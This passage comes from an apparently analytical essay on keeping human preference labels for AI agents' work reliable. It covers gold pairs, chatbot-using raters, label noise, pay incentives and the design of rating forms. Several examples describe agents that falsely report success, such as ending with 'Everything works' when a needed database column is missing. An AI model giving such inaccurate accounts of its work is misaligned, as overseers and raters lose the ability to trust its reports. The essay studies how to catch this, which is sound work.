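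In Xu and Malkin's survey, participants read an explanatory paragraph and answered a multiple-choice question about it. Of the 46 suspected chatbot users, 67.4% answered correctly, compared with 90.9% of the other 153 participants. About 15 suspects and 14 others therefore failed, so the question missed two thirds of the suspects, and almost half of those who failed it weren't suspects. Some of these non-suspects may have been careless without using a chatbot, but a developer who dropped everyone after one mistake would probably lose some careful raters too.

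Xu and Malkin gave the question to three commercial chatbots, and all three answered it correctly. The researchers suggest that the suspects used chatbots for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. If so, the check caught careless clicking, and anyone who had pasted the question into a chatbot would have passed.

### Gold pairs in which the wrong output looks better

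Gold questions test whether a rater was right, but the way people usually choose them can let raters who don't check pass. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) took its four test questions from examples on which annotators had agreed very strongly. This is a sensible way to find out whether people understand a set of categories. When raters judge agents' work, though, they tend to agree strongly on pairs in which the better output is obvious at a glance. If the original raters didn't check, they might even have agreed on the wrong answer.

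Choosing gold examples by agreement also leaves out the difficult cases. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowdworkers labeled texts, half of them chosen because language models agreed on the label and half because they didn't. The crowdworkers disagreed more on the texts that had divided the models. A gold set made only of clear examples therefore provides little evidence of how raters handle ambiguous ones.

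A rater who judges by appearance will pass a gold pair if the right output also looks better, so pairs meant to detect this habit should set a polished wrong output against a plain right one. For the web form, the wrong output could end with a checklist and "Everything works", although the database has no column for the new address. The right output could add the column and end with "Added the field and its column." A rater who tried to save an address would quickly see that only the second output works.

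Suppose a rater judges 20 such pairs and needs at least 14 right to pass. If the rater has the same chance p of being right on each pair, independently of the others, then:

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ(1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 20

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k of the 20 pairs right. A checker who is right 90% of the time passes with probability 0.998, a coin-flipper with probability 0.058, and someone who goes by appearance and is right only 30% of the time with probability below 0.001. The table compares these results with those for a test of 20 ordinary gold pairs, in which the right output also looks better.

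| Rater | Right on ordinary pairs | Passes ordinary test | Right on polished-wrong pairs | Passes polished-wrong test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every pair | 90% | 0.998 | 90% | 0.998 |
| Checks half, otherwise goes by appearance | 80% | 0.913 | 60% | 0.250 |
| Goes by appearance | 70% | 0.608 | 30% | below 0.001 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 0.058 | 50% | 0.058 |
| Has learned to favour the plainer output | 30% | below 0.001 | 70% | 0.608 |
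| Picks the worse output on purpose | 10% | below 0.001 | 10% | below 0.001 |

*Hypothetical raters; both tests have 20 pairs and a pass mark of 14*

A developer should use both kinds of pair and score them separately. If the plainer output were right in every gold pair, raters could learn to pick it and pass without checking. Comparing the two scores also distinguishes raters who go by appearance from saboteurs, who do badly on both tests. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) quotes a contractor for several AI companies who admitted to either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output.

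Raising the pass mark to 16 would cut the chance of passing the polished-wrong test to 0.006 for the coin-flipper and 0.051 for the rater who checks half the pairs. But it would also cut the chance from 0.79 to 0.41 for a rater who checks every pair but misses the fault often enough to be right only 75% of the time. A rater may score low because they were unwilling to check or because they were unable to find the error, so it helps to see whether they opened the relevant files.

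The polished-wrong pairs can also be used to estimate the checking rate. If checkers are right 90% of the time and non-checkers 30%, the expected score is 30% plus 60% of the checking rate. An average score of 42% would imply that raters check 20% of the time. For one rater with 20 pairs, this estimate could easily be off by 36 percentage points in either direction. With 200 raters and enough different pairs, the margin shrinks to about 3 points, so the method is much better at measuring a whole collection than at judging one person.

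Someone has to establish the right answers by testing the work, since a vote would bring back the original problem. Raters must also be able to find the fault with the tools and time they have. Developers need to replace the gold pairs regularly because raters could share the answers, especially if pay depends on them. Cox describes Slack channels where contractors on OpenAI projects ask each other for advice, and answers could spread the same way.

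Gold pairs don't suit ordinary users. As Cai and Li point out, a chat platform doesn't choose what its users ask and can't require them to judge the same pair again.

### Why written reasons don't prove attention

Raters' explanations of their choices may not show that they thought about them. Wu tested this with 50 people on Prolific, who each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of the choices, Wu showed each person the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had chosen, and asked for a reason. Participants failed to point out the swap in 182 of 200 cases (91%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four swaps.

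One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Overall, 21% of the reasons described the swapped-in answer, 34.5% described the answer the person had chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to match to either ("Good response. I like it"). When people missed a swap, their reasons were about as long as their other reasons and took about as long to write.

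These results don't show that people made the original choices carelessly. Someone could compare two answers carefully and then trust the page when it showed the wrong one as their choice. Wu's page showed only one answer and no letter, while many rating tools keep both answers visible. More than a third of the reasons matched the original choice, so many participants evidently remembered something of what they had read. Nine people who had never objected described the trick afterwards, so some had noticed a swap without saying so.

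A fluent explanation is weak evidence that a rater compared the outputs, and even weaker evidence that they tested anything. An explanation that quotes the error message shown when someone tries to save an address would be better evidence, because the agent's closing message doesn't contain that error.

### Why bad labels can escape notice in the reward model

Bad labels may barely lower a reward model's accuracy, even when they change its preferences. Wu tested their effect by randomly swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a public dataset of 160,800 training pairs. When 10% of the labels were swapped, the smaller of two reward models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on the test pairs, but it reversed about 11% of the preferences of the model trained on the original labels.

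Accuracy hardly moved because the reversals mostly cancelled out. About 6% of the test pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some reversals might appear between any two training runs, so the bad labels may not have caused all of them. But a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss almost all of this change.

The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps reversed about 40% of the model's preferences, while swapping the same number on the clearest pairs reversed 23%. Swapping half of all labels at random reversed 44%. Careless raters probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so an estimate based on random errors may understate the harm.

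Wu's reward models were small, and the larger one was less sensitive to wrong labels. Mislabeling about 33% of pairs halved its average score gap between chosen and rejected answers, compared with 16% for the smaller one. Raters' shared preference for confident endings could be even harder to notice than random errors. If the same raters label the training and test pairs, a reward model that learns their preference will predict the test labels more accurately.

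### Raters who hand the work to a chatbot

Estimates of chatbot use vary widely. In the basic version of their survey, which ran in July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk of using chatbots. The MTurk figure may partly reflect organised activity, because 40.8% of those participants had closely related internet addresses. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) classified 30.55% of responses in post-2022 surveys as AI-generated, but its detectors were language models, which can mistake human writing for AI text.

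Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers about chatbot use in their own data. Of 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed it. The share was higher among those with more than five years' experience (60%), which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers had missed it. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using AI to answer it.

All these figures concern written answers. A rater who asks a chatbot which output is better and clicks "A" leaves no text to examine, so the rate of AI use could be quite different for preference labels. Some professional raters clearly do use AI. Cox found that companies had dismissed several contractors working on OpenAI's models for it, and one contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands.

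Writing style gives only limited help in catching raters who use chatbots. An internal document that Cox obtained tells reviewers of the contractors' work to avoid AI detection tools, which it calls unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. Records of copying and pasting are more informative. Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied text from the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, as well as people who pasted at least once per written question. They also counted anyone who admitted using AI. Two people who read the answers without these records accepted 11 participants whom the rules had flagged and suspected six whom the rules had not. Nobody knew for certain who had used a chatbot, so the rules could have been wrong too.

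Preventing chatbot use isn't easy either. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 participants on Prolific not to use AI, they suspected none of using it, compared with four of the 50 who weren't asked, a difference that could be due to chance. When they blocked pasting on MTurk, 29.4% of responses were very low quality, such as a bare "yes" to an open question. Software agents that operate a browser could avoid detection by paste records. Xu and Malkin found none in their survey, which predated wide access to such agents. In their later tests, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer.

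When a rater gets a label from a chatbot, the developer records an AI judge's label as human. If many raters use the same chatbot, its mistakes will look like agreement among independent people. A capable agent that ran the program might still judge it better than a hurried person, and would pass the gold pairs. Chatbot labels may be acceptable if the developer only wants to know which program works, but not if the labels are supposed to record what people prefer.

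### What to do with flagged labels

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers, 44 of whom had noticed chatbot use. Of these, 56.8% excluded the affected answers, 27.3% kept them with a warning label and 13.6% kept them without special treatment (respondents could select more than one option). In addition, 38.6% rejected the workers' submissions and 15.9% withheld payment. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that penalising people on unreliable signals is an ethical problem and can waste valid data.

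The developer's response should depend on the likely cause. A rater who opens the files but misses the fault may need training or easier tasks. A rater who rushes may slow down if prompted. When a rater fails the polished-wrong pairs and never opens a file, the developer has much better grounds for giving that rater's labels less weight in training or dropping them.

Slightly reducing the weight of labels from raters who don't check may not be enough. In the earlier example, these raters supplied 80% of the labels, and verified work won 37% of comparisons. Even if a developer identified all of them and halved the weight of their labels, verified work would win only 42%. It would win most comparisons only if the weight fell below about 0.19. To get the same result by dropping labels, the developer would have to remove more than 81% of theirs without losing any from raters who check.

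Dropping so many labels is expensive. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowdworkers on a language task. They had paid all 41, so the cost of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33.

#### Models that infer rater quality

A developer can estimate each person's reliability from their choices instead of setting a cut-off by hand. Cai and Li do this for ordinary users by always pairing an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's answer more often, while careless users should pick each about half the time.

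Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen examples to estimate how often an attentive person would pick the stronger model. An algorithm then starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users, estimates each user's level from their choices, and uses those estimates to improve the guess. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing much. If experts prefer the stronger model 70% of the time and a user picks it 60% of the time, that user's attentiveness is about 0.5. With 50 choices alone, this estimate would be uncertain by roughly 0.7 in either direction, so the method needs a lot of data per user.

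Cai and Li report that filtering users in this way improved the models they trained. But their formula assumes that careless users choose at random, so it is unsuitable for finding people who judge by appearance. If the stronger model also writes more confident endings, these people will seem highly attentive. If the weaker model does, they may pick the stronger one less than half the time, a rate the formula doesn't allow for at any level of attentiveness. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting each person's labels by that person's consistency, but someone who always picks the confident ending would get full weight.

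#### The risk of removing minority views

Filters can also remove people for disagreeing. Eckman and colleagues cite research in which American labellers were more likely than Indian labellers to see a bird in ambiguous images. If a developer measured quality by agreement with the majority, a few careful Indian labellers in a mostly American group could look unreliable. Cai and Li's method carries a similar risk for users who sincerely prefer the weaker model's style.

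Removing the less consistent raters from Ghafouri and colleagues' data changed 18.6% of the harm verdicts. Those raters were also more permissive, so the majority became stricter without them. Removing them might correct for careless answers, or it might exclude the views of people who really do see less harm in those requests.

Developers can reduce this risk by basing quality scores only on gold pairs with testable answers, such as whether an address saves, and not on questions of taste or values. They should also compare the labels before and after filtering, and check whether the filter removes some groups of raters more often than others. If they keep the flagged labels and the reason for each flag, they can train a reward model with and without those labels and see which preferences change.

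## Paying raters to check

Filtering out careless labels protects the model, but the developer has already paid for them. Paying differently might persuade raters to check in the first place. Checking takes the rater effort, but the developer receives only the label. If the developer pays the same for checked and unchecked labels, a rater who cares only about money won't check. Economists call this problem moral hazard and study it with principal-agent models, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work that the principal can't fully observe.

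Raters' effort is partly visible, because some platforms monitor their workers. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints on 27 October 2026 about the tracking of freelancers on Scale AI's Outlier platform. Scale AI rejected the allegations, and regulators have not established any wrongdoing. Even a full screen recording would show only that a rater opened a file, not whether the rater understood it.

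### What raters earn and how long they get

Advertised pay varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates on 5 December 2026, with most between $35 and $150. The same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* found one platform advertising $300 an hour and another $24 for law, medicine and finance jobs open to Americans. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour.

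Workers report much lower pay than the advertised rates. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, surveyed 160 American data workers and found a median wage of $15 an hour (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% earned anything while they waited. The survey covers several kinds of data work, and a union's survey may attract people with complaints, so its median isn't directly comparable with those rates.

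Time limits probably affect checking more than the hourly rate does. In the same survey by the union, part of the Communications Workers of America, 69% of workers had to meet average times for their tasks, and more than half of them said these times were often too short to do the task accurately. One worker described being paid for only five minutes when a five-minute task took ten. At the median wage of $15 an hour, that works out to $7.50 an hour. Another said that some projects paid nothing for a task that ran over the maximum time. In Fortune (2024), a Google Search rater described a timer that allowed a few minutes per search result, less than the job required.

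A rater paid by the hour with no time limit loses no money by checking, though checking may still be tedious. If paid time is limited, the rater does any checking beyond the limit without pay.

### How large a bonus has to be

A developer can offer a bonus for each gold question the rater gets right. The rater doesn't know which items are gold questions, so the bonus gives them a reason to check all of them. For a rater who wants to earn as much as possible, checking pays if:

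B × g × Δ ≥ c

Here B is the bonus, g is the chance that an item is a gold question, Δ is the increase in the chance of a right answer when the rater checks, and c is the rater's cost of checking one item.

Suppose a check takes six minutes and the rater values their time at $20 an hour, so each check costs them $2. If 10% of items are gold questions, which have known answers, and checking raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, the bonus must be at least 2 / (0.1 × 0.4), or $50 per gold question passed, to cover that cost. If the check takes one minute, about $8.33 is enough.

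| Time to check | Cost to the rater | Bonus needed with 10% gold | Bonus needed with 25% gold | Average bonus per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | $2.00 | $50.00 | $20.00 | $4.50 |
| 3 minutes | $1.00 | $25.00 | $10.00 | $2.25 |
| 1 minute | $0.33 | $8.33 | $3.33 | $0.75 |

*Hypothetical rater who values time at $20 an hour; checking raises accuracy from 50% to 90%*

The last column gives the developer's average cost over all items, gold or not. Using more gold questions shrinks each bonus but leaves this average unchanged, and raters spend more of their time on questions whose answers the developer already has. With six-minute checks, the developer pays $4.50 in bonuses to get $2 worth of checking, because a rater who guessed would still collect $2.50.

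The improvement in accuracy, Δ, depends on the gold questions. The rater in the previous section who judged by appearance was right on 70% of ordinary gold pairs and 30% of pairs with a polished wrong output. That rater would need a bonus of $100 to make a six-minute check worthwhile if all the gold pairs were ordinary, but only about $33 if they all had polished wrong outputs.

Base pay doesn't appear in the formula because the rater gets it either way. Raising it can make checking more expensive. If a specialist could earn $50 an hour elsewhere, six minutes of checking costs $5 and the bonus needed rises to $125. But higher pay helps if raters expect to lose the job for failing gold questions. Someone who would drop from $50 an hour to $20, at 20 hours a week, would lose $600 a week, which could be a stronger incentive than any bonus in the table.

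The formula also assumes that each rater judges a fixed number of items. If raters can take as many as they like, checking uses time in which they could earn more bonuses. Suppose judging by appearance takes two minutes and checking adds six. In eight minutes, a rater can check one item, with a 90% chance of being right, or judge four by appearance and get two right on average. Judging by appearance earns more than twice as much in bonuses, however large the bonus is. The developer would have to limit the number of items per rater, pay for the time spent checking, or stop giving work to raters who fail too often.

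If checking adds only one minute, a rater can check two items in six minutes and average 1.8 right answers, or guess on three and average 1.5. Checking then earns more in bonuses, and a large enough bonus can make up for the lost base pay on the third item. Changing the task to make checks quicker can therefore persuade raters to check when a bonus alone, however large, would not.

### Two models of pay and monitoring

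The calculation so far treats a small chance of $50 as worth its average value, but many people prefer steadier pay. *How Humans Help LLMs* and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* take this into account. In both, the rater chooses how carefully to work, and each further improvement takes at least as much extra effort as the last. The developer knows enough about the rater to predict how they will respond to a contract, but can't see how carefully they work. Both papers examine how close inspecting n items can bring the developer to the ideal result, which is the one they could get if effort were visible.

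*How Humans Help LLMs* compares two ways to inspect a rater's work. An expert can label the same items, but close comparisons give careful people good reason to disagree. On three of four preference datasets, reliably telling careful raters from careless ones would take 100 to 500 items per rater, even under very favourable assumptions. For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, the expert would be redoing much of the work. The paper therefore proposes paying raters for consistency on repeated items. If η is the share of items the rater judges carefully, the chance of giving the same answer twice is:

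½ + η(1 − δ)/2

δ allows for careful raters who change their minds. When δ is 0.1, a rater who is always careful repeats 95% of answers, and one who is careful half the time repeats 72.5%.

The paper then compares two contracts. A binary contract pays a fixed bonus if the rater passes a test on the inspected items, and a linear contract pays in proportion to the average result. With n inspected items, the developer's loss compared with the ideal shrinks like 1/√(n log n) under the binary contract and like 1/n under the linear one, and no other contract shrinks it faster than 1/n. Inspecting 100 items instead of 25 would cut the loss to about 42% of its former size under the binary contract and to 25% under the linear one. These rates describe large samples, so they don't establish which contract is better with only 20 items.

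The binary contract does worse because raters adjust to the pass mark. As the test gets more precise, they can work less carefully and still expect to pass, so they still run some risk of narrowly failing. Raters who dislike risk have to be compensated for it. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* proves a similar result for a broader class of tests. In its model, the developer estimates a rater's level of care from their answers to gold questions and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough. If effort were fixed, uncertainty about the outcome would shrink exponentially with the number of gold questions, n. Because raters adjust, it shrinks only like 1/√(n log n).

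For a developer with plenty of gold questions, these results favour paying raters for each one they pass rather than offering a single all-or-nothing bonus. The advice to pay for consistency is riskier, because a rater who always picks the confident ending would collect the full payment without checking anything. The numerical tests in *How Humans Help LLMs* apply assumed costs and preferences to existing datasets, so they can't show how real raters would respond.

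#### An experiment with gold questions

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* includes an experiment with real raters. Ninety people recruited on Prolific picked the safer of two responses in nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions. Half the participants got realistic gold questions, and the other half got the same two questions with an added instruction to choose a particular response. Everyone who answered both gold questions correctly earned a bonus worth half the base payment.

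People who passed the realistic gold questions were right on 92.2% of the other seven comparisons, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. With the added instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The realistic questions separated good raters from poor ones somewhat better, with a gap of 11.1 points against 7. With 45 people in each group, though, that difference could easily be chance.

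The experiment tests only detection. Both groups could earn the same bonus, so it doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. The incentive was also small. Someone guessing at random passes both gold questions 25% of the time, and someone who is right 90% of the time passes both 81% of the time, so accuracy raised expected pay by about 28% of the base payment, spread over nine comparisons. That might be enough to get people to read two short responses, but not to install and test a program.

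### Paying for honest confidence

A bonus for right answers gives raters no reason to admit that they are unsure. A proper scoring rule does, because raters maximise their average pay by stating exactly how confident they are. Suppose a rater states a probability p that a program works, and the developer pays:

$10 × [1 − (x − p)²]

Here x is 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. A rater who thinks there is a 70% chance that it works earns, on average, $7.90 by saying 70%, $7.50 by saying 50%, and $7.00 by saying 100%.

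The drawback is that the rule also pays raters well when they have no idea of the answer. If checking takes a rater from 50% confidence to a well-founded 90%, average pay rises only from $7.50 to $9.10. If 10% of questions were gold questions, the developer would have to raise the maximum payment from $10 to $125 to cover a $2 check, and a rater who always answered "50%" would collect $93.75 per gold question.

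Wen and colleagues deliberately chose a different scheme for the people who judged their models' programs:

| Evaluator's stated confidence | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| 50% (unsure) | $2 | $2 |

An evaluator with no idea whether a program works earns $5 on average by claiming to be certain, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by admitting they are unsure (50%). Claiming certainty pays best for any evaluator who picks the likelier answer. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage evaluators from choosing 50%, and warn readers not to treat the stated confidence as a true probability. Their scheme suits a developer who needs a decision on every item, but would be a poor choice for one who plans to give confident labels more weight in training.

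### Paying raters to agree

Unlike gold questions and scoring rules, peer prediction doesn't need known answers, because it compares raters' answers with one another. *How Humans Help LLMs* cites Miller and colleagues (2005) and Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) among the researchers who have designed such contracts. If raters were paid simply for agreeing, they could all earn the money by always answering "works". One version therefore pays for how much more often two raters agree about the same output than about different outputs. Raters who always answer "works" then earn nothing, because they agree equally often in both cases.

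This payment scheme fails if raters share a shortcut that varies between outputs, such as whether the output looks finished. Suppose half the outputs work and half look finished, and appearance matches correctness 70% of the time. Raters who check are right 90% of the time, and raters who go by appearance give the verdict it suggests 95% of the time. The payment is $10 times the difference between the two rates of agreement.

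| Pair of raters | Agree on the same output | Agree on different outputs | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always answer "works" | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Both flip coins | 50% | 50% | $0 |
| Both check | 82% | 50% | $3.20 |
| Both go by appearance | 90.5% | 50% | $4.05 |
| One checks, one goes by appearance | 64.4% | 50% | $1.44 |

*Hypothetical raters whose mistakes are independent*

Judging by appearance earns more than checking here, because raters can more easily agree on how something looks than on whether it works. The first rater in the group to start checking would lose $2.61 per item, plus the time spent checking. Peer prediction is therefore dangerous when most raters don't check. Comparing each rater with someone who definitely did check would fix the incentive, but the developer would be paying for something close to a gold question. Peer prediction makes more sense for matters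 of taste, where a shared reaction to appearance may be part of what the developer wants to learn.

### Whether bonuses and reminders work

The evidence on bonuses is mixed. The bonus in *Bias in the Loop* didn't seem to improve accuracy, but it went only to the most accurate annotators, so those who didn't expect to win had little incentive.

Wen and colleagues paid evaluators for accuracy on every item. For programs, going from a blind guess to 90% accuracy raised average pay per item from $5 to $8.20. If a check takes the full ten minutes, the extra $3.20 works out to about $19 an hour. The evaluators used nearly all their time, as the formula would predict, but without a group on flat pay we can't tell how much the bonus contributed. Even with the bonus, they approved more wrong programs after the model was trained than before.

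Warning people when they answer too quickly has had more encouraging results, at least in surveys. Eckman and colleagues, who cite a 2017 study by Conrad and colleagues, suggest trying similar prompts on labelling tasks, and reminding people who keep choosing the same option that the task is important. For raters judging agents' work, it would make more sense to trigger the reminder when they submit a verdict without opening the changed files, since a warning about speed may only make them wait before clicking.

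Reminders about rules may also help, but the evidence is weak. Suspected AI use fell when Xu and Malkin asked people to avoid it, though chance could explain the drop.

### How bonuses can backfire

Large bonuses give raters a reason to work out which items are gold questions. In the six-minute example, a rater who could recognise them would check only those. This would cost the rater an average of 20 cents per item and earn $4.50 in bonuses, while the other 90% of labels went unchecked. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* warns that having too few gold questions leaves a system open to this kind of attack, and suggests using between a few tens and a hundred. Gold questions should also look like the other items.

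Bonuses can also encourage raters to find fault with everything. Suppose raters judge one output at a time, and 80% of the gold outputs contain an error because the developer wanted to test whether raters notice errors. A rater who rejects every gold output will be right 80% of the time. Checking raises that only to 90%, so the bonus would have to be $200 to make a six-minute check worthwhile. Worse, raters who rejected ordinary items out of the same habit would penalise correct work. Including equal numbers of sound and faulty gold outputs removes the advantage of always rejecting. A bonus for each fault reported would bring the problem back, unless raters were also penalised for false alarms.

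Rating rules can also discourage raters from admitting that they can't judge a response. According to CWA, Google used to encourage raters to pass specialised AI-generated content to someone else if they lacked the expertise to judge it, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A bonus that pays only for right answers has a similar effect. If the bonus is $50 per gold question, a rater who can't run the program earns an average of $25 per question by guessing and nothing by admitting the problem.

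A "couldn't check" option would let raters report when they couldn't check an answer. The evidence that Eckman and colleagues review suggests that people wouldn't often use it to avoid work. In one experiment, fewer than 3% of labellers chose "don't know" when it was offered. In another study, labellers marked themselves as uncertain more often on some kinds of text, and the model had trouble with the same kinds. But neither study attached a large bonus to the answers.

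If there is a bonus, "couldn't check" has to pay slightly more than guessing and less than checking. In the six-minute example, only one item in ten is gold, so checking costs the rater $20 per gold question. If a right answer to a gold question paid $60 and "couldn't check" paid $31, guessing would earn $30 on average and checking $34 after costs. Raters who could check would do so, and those who couldn't would earn the most by admitting it. If a check took one minute, payments of $10 for a right answer and $5.25 for "couldn't check" would be enough.

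## Designing the rating task so that checking is easy

A bonus has to pay for the time a rater spends checking, so a form that makes checks quicker also lets the developer offer a smaller bonus. On the usual form, the rater sees two outputs and picks the better one. To check them, the rater has to work out what to test, find the agent's records and decide what would count as a fault. The developer can do most of this in advance. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), which compared six rating and ranking interfaces with 360 people, argues that anyone who measures preferences has to design an interface before fitting a model.

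The table lists the main choices in the order a rater meets them.

| Stage | Design choice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Ask about specific claims before overall preference | Tests of split questions on tweets; untested on agents' work |
| Ending | Hold back the closing message, or rewrite it neutrally | Related findings only; untested as a rating design |
| Evidence | Put the agent's records beside each claim | Tests on fact-checking; untested on agents' reports |
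| AI help | Show what an AI checker or critic found | Tests of its accuracy; effect on raters of agents' work untested |
| Timing | Ask for the rating once the outcome is known | Tests in simulated shopping, with an AI as the rater in training |

### Asking about claims before preferences

A rater can answer "Which output is better?" from the closing messages alone, but has to look at what the agent did to answer "Did the agent try saving an address?" In Krosnick's strong satisficing, people skip steps such as looking things up, and a specific question at least tells them what to look up.

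The form should list the claims in each agent's report. It should also list what the user asked for, because an agent that says little makes few false claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that had to put drop-down menus on a web page. It updated one part of the page and reported, "All changes are in place", but the separate controls for adding and editing entries still used text boxes. A rater who checked only the updated part would have found nothing wrong, so someone should write the list of requirements before seeing either output.

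The proposal to use claim-first questions has not been tested on agents' work. The nearest evidence comes from *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), in which Kern, Eckman and colleagues had 917 people label 3,000 tweets as hateful, offensive, both or neither. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts, then trained separate language models on the labels from each.

| Layout | Offensive | Hateful | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hateful |
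|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hateful first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hateful, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hateful | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

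*Results from Kern and colleagues; accuracy gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label*

People applied both labels more often when the questions were on separate screens. Models trained on those labels were 2 to 3 points better at recognising offensive tweets, but the results for hateful tweets were mixed. On a second measure of accuracy, the single-screen labels produced the best model for hateful tweets. Kern and colleagues say of their own study that no layout was clearly superior, though Eckman and colleagues cite it as a clear success for splitting questions. Accuracy here means agreement with other people's labels, since nobody can look up whether a tweet is offensive. Whether a form saves an address has a definite answer, so splitting might help more there, or matter less.

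Results from the last two layouts suggest that raters should finish with one output before moving on. People who went through all the tweets a second time to apply the second label used it less often than people who started with that label, perhaps because they were tired. The earlier finding that people flagged fewer tweets as they went along is consistent with this, though Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, describes that effect as small. Question order matters too. In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), which Kern and colleagues describe, people called 46.6% of tweets hateful when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The tool should therefore shuffle the order of the claims.

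#### The answer choices

Eckman and colleagues warn that yes/no questions can encourage people to say "yes" whatever the question. "Is this claim true?" carries that risk. A safer question is "What does the record show?", with the choices "supports the claim", "contradicts it", "doesn't settle it" and "I couldn't check". Raters probably won't use the last choice just to avoid checking. In Beck and colleagues' 2022 experiment, fewer than 3% of labellers chose the "don't know" option, and it didn't change the overall mix of labels. But checking a tweet takes seconds, so raters might use the option more when a check takes several minutes.

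Each answer a rater can give should also take the same amount of work. *Bias in the Loop* tested unequal work with 2,784 participants, who reviewed emissions figures that the researchers presented as an AI's reading of company reports. Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They marked fewer figures as wrong than the others did, so they accepted more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% without the extra step, and a fuller analysis found no difference in accuracy.

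For preference training, accepting errors is more harmful than rejecting correct work, because it rewards unfinished work. If the developer wants a reason for each answer, the form should ask for one whichever way the rater answers. It could ask the rater to click on the line of the record that settles the claim.

#### Practice and wording

Developers can also teach raters what to look for. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tried this with a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for every coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. People compared two short stretches of play. They could add up the points in each, or judge how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best ones available. The second standard, called regret, can favour a vehicle that is heading sensibly for the goal but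 hasn't arrived.

Showing either number on the screen clearly moved people's choices towards that standard. Teaching people to calculate it and letting them practise with feedback did too, though each group had only ten people. Rewording the question changed choices less. With nine people per group, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted choices slightly towards points, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no statistically significant effect.

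Training also had limits. After people learned to calculate regret in one game and switched to another, their choices followed regret no more closely than those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, although untrained people already leaned towards regret and so had less room to change. People who learned to add up points did choose that way, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed comparatively badly.

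These results support giving raters a few practice comparisons with feedback, on the same kind of work they will judge, more than they support wording the question carefully. Long instructions are a poor substitute for practice because, as Eckman and colleagues note, survey respondents tend not to read instructions. Nobody in the delivery game was judging text or code, so the benefit for agents' work is untested.

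### Holding back the closing message

If raters read "Everything works" first, they may treat the question as settled, as the medical students did when a misleading finding came early. The rating tool could hide the closing message until the rater has marked the claims. It would list each claim as a plain sentence, so that "All done, everything works" becomes "The new field works."

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people relied less on an AI's advice when they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. This partly supports hiding the agent's final message, though an agent's report on its own work isn't quite the same as advice. Hiding the message may also achieve little by itself, since removing it only slightly improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to spot false successes in Advani's tests.

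The developer could instead rewrite all endings in one neutral form, with the same headings and roughly the same length. Wording can affect ratings. In a survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues asked 15 people to rate how harmful various requests were on a 100-point scale. Ratings for two wordings of the same request differed by an average of 17.7 points, but the survey included only two such pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in one of them.

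The person or model rewriting the endings must not add anything to them. Suppose the neutral form has a heading for untested steps, and an agent that tested nothing wrote "All done, everything works." If the rewriter filled in that heading from the agent's record, the rater would credit the agent with an honest disclosure it didn't make.

#### Scoring the report separately

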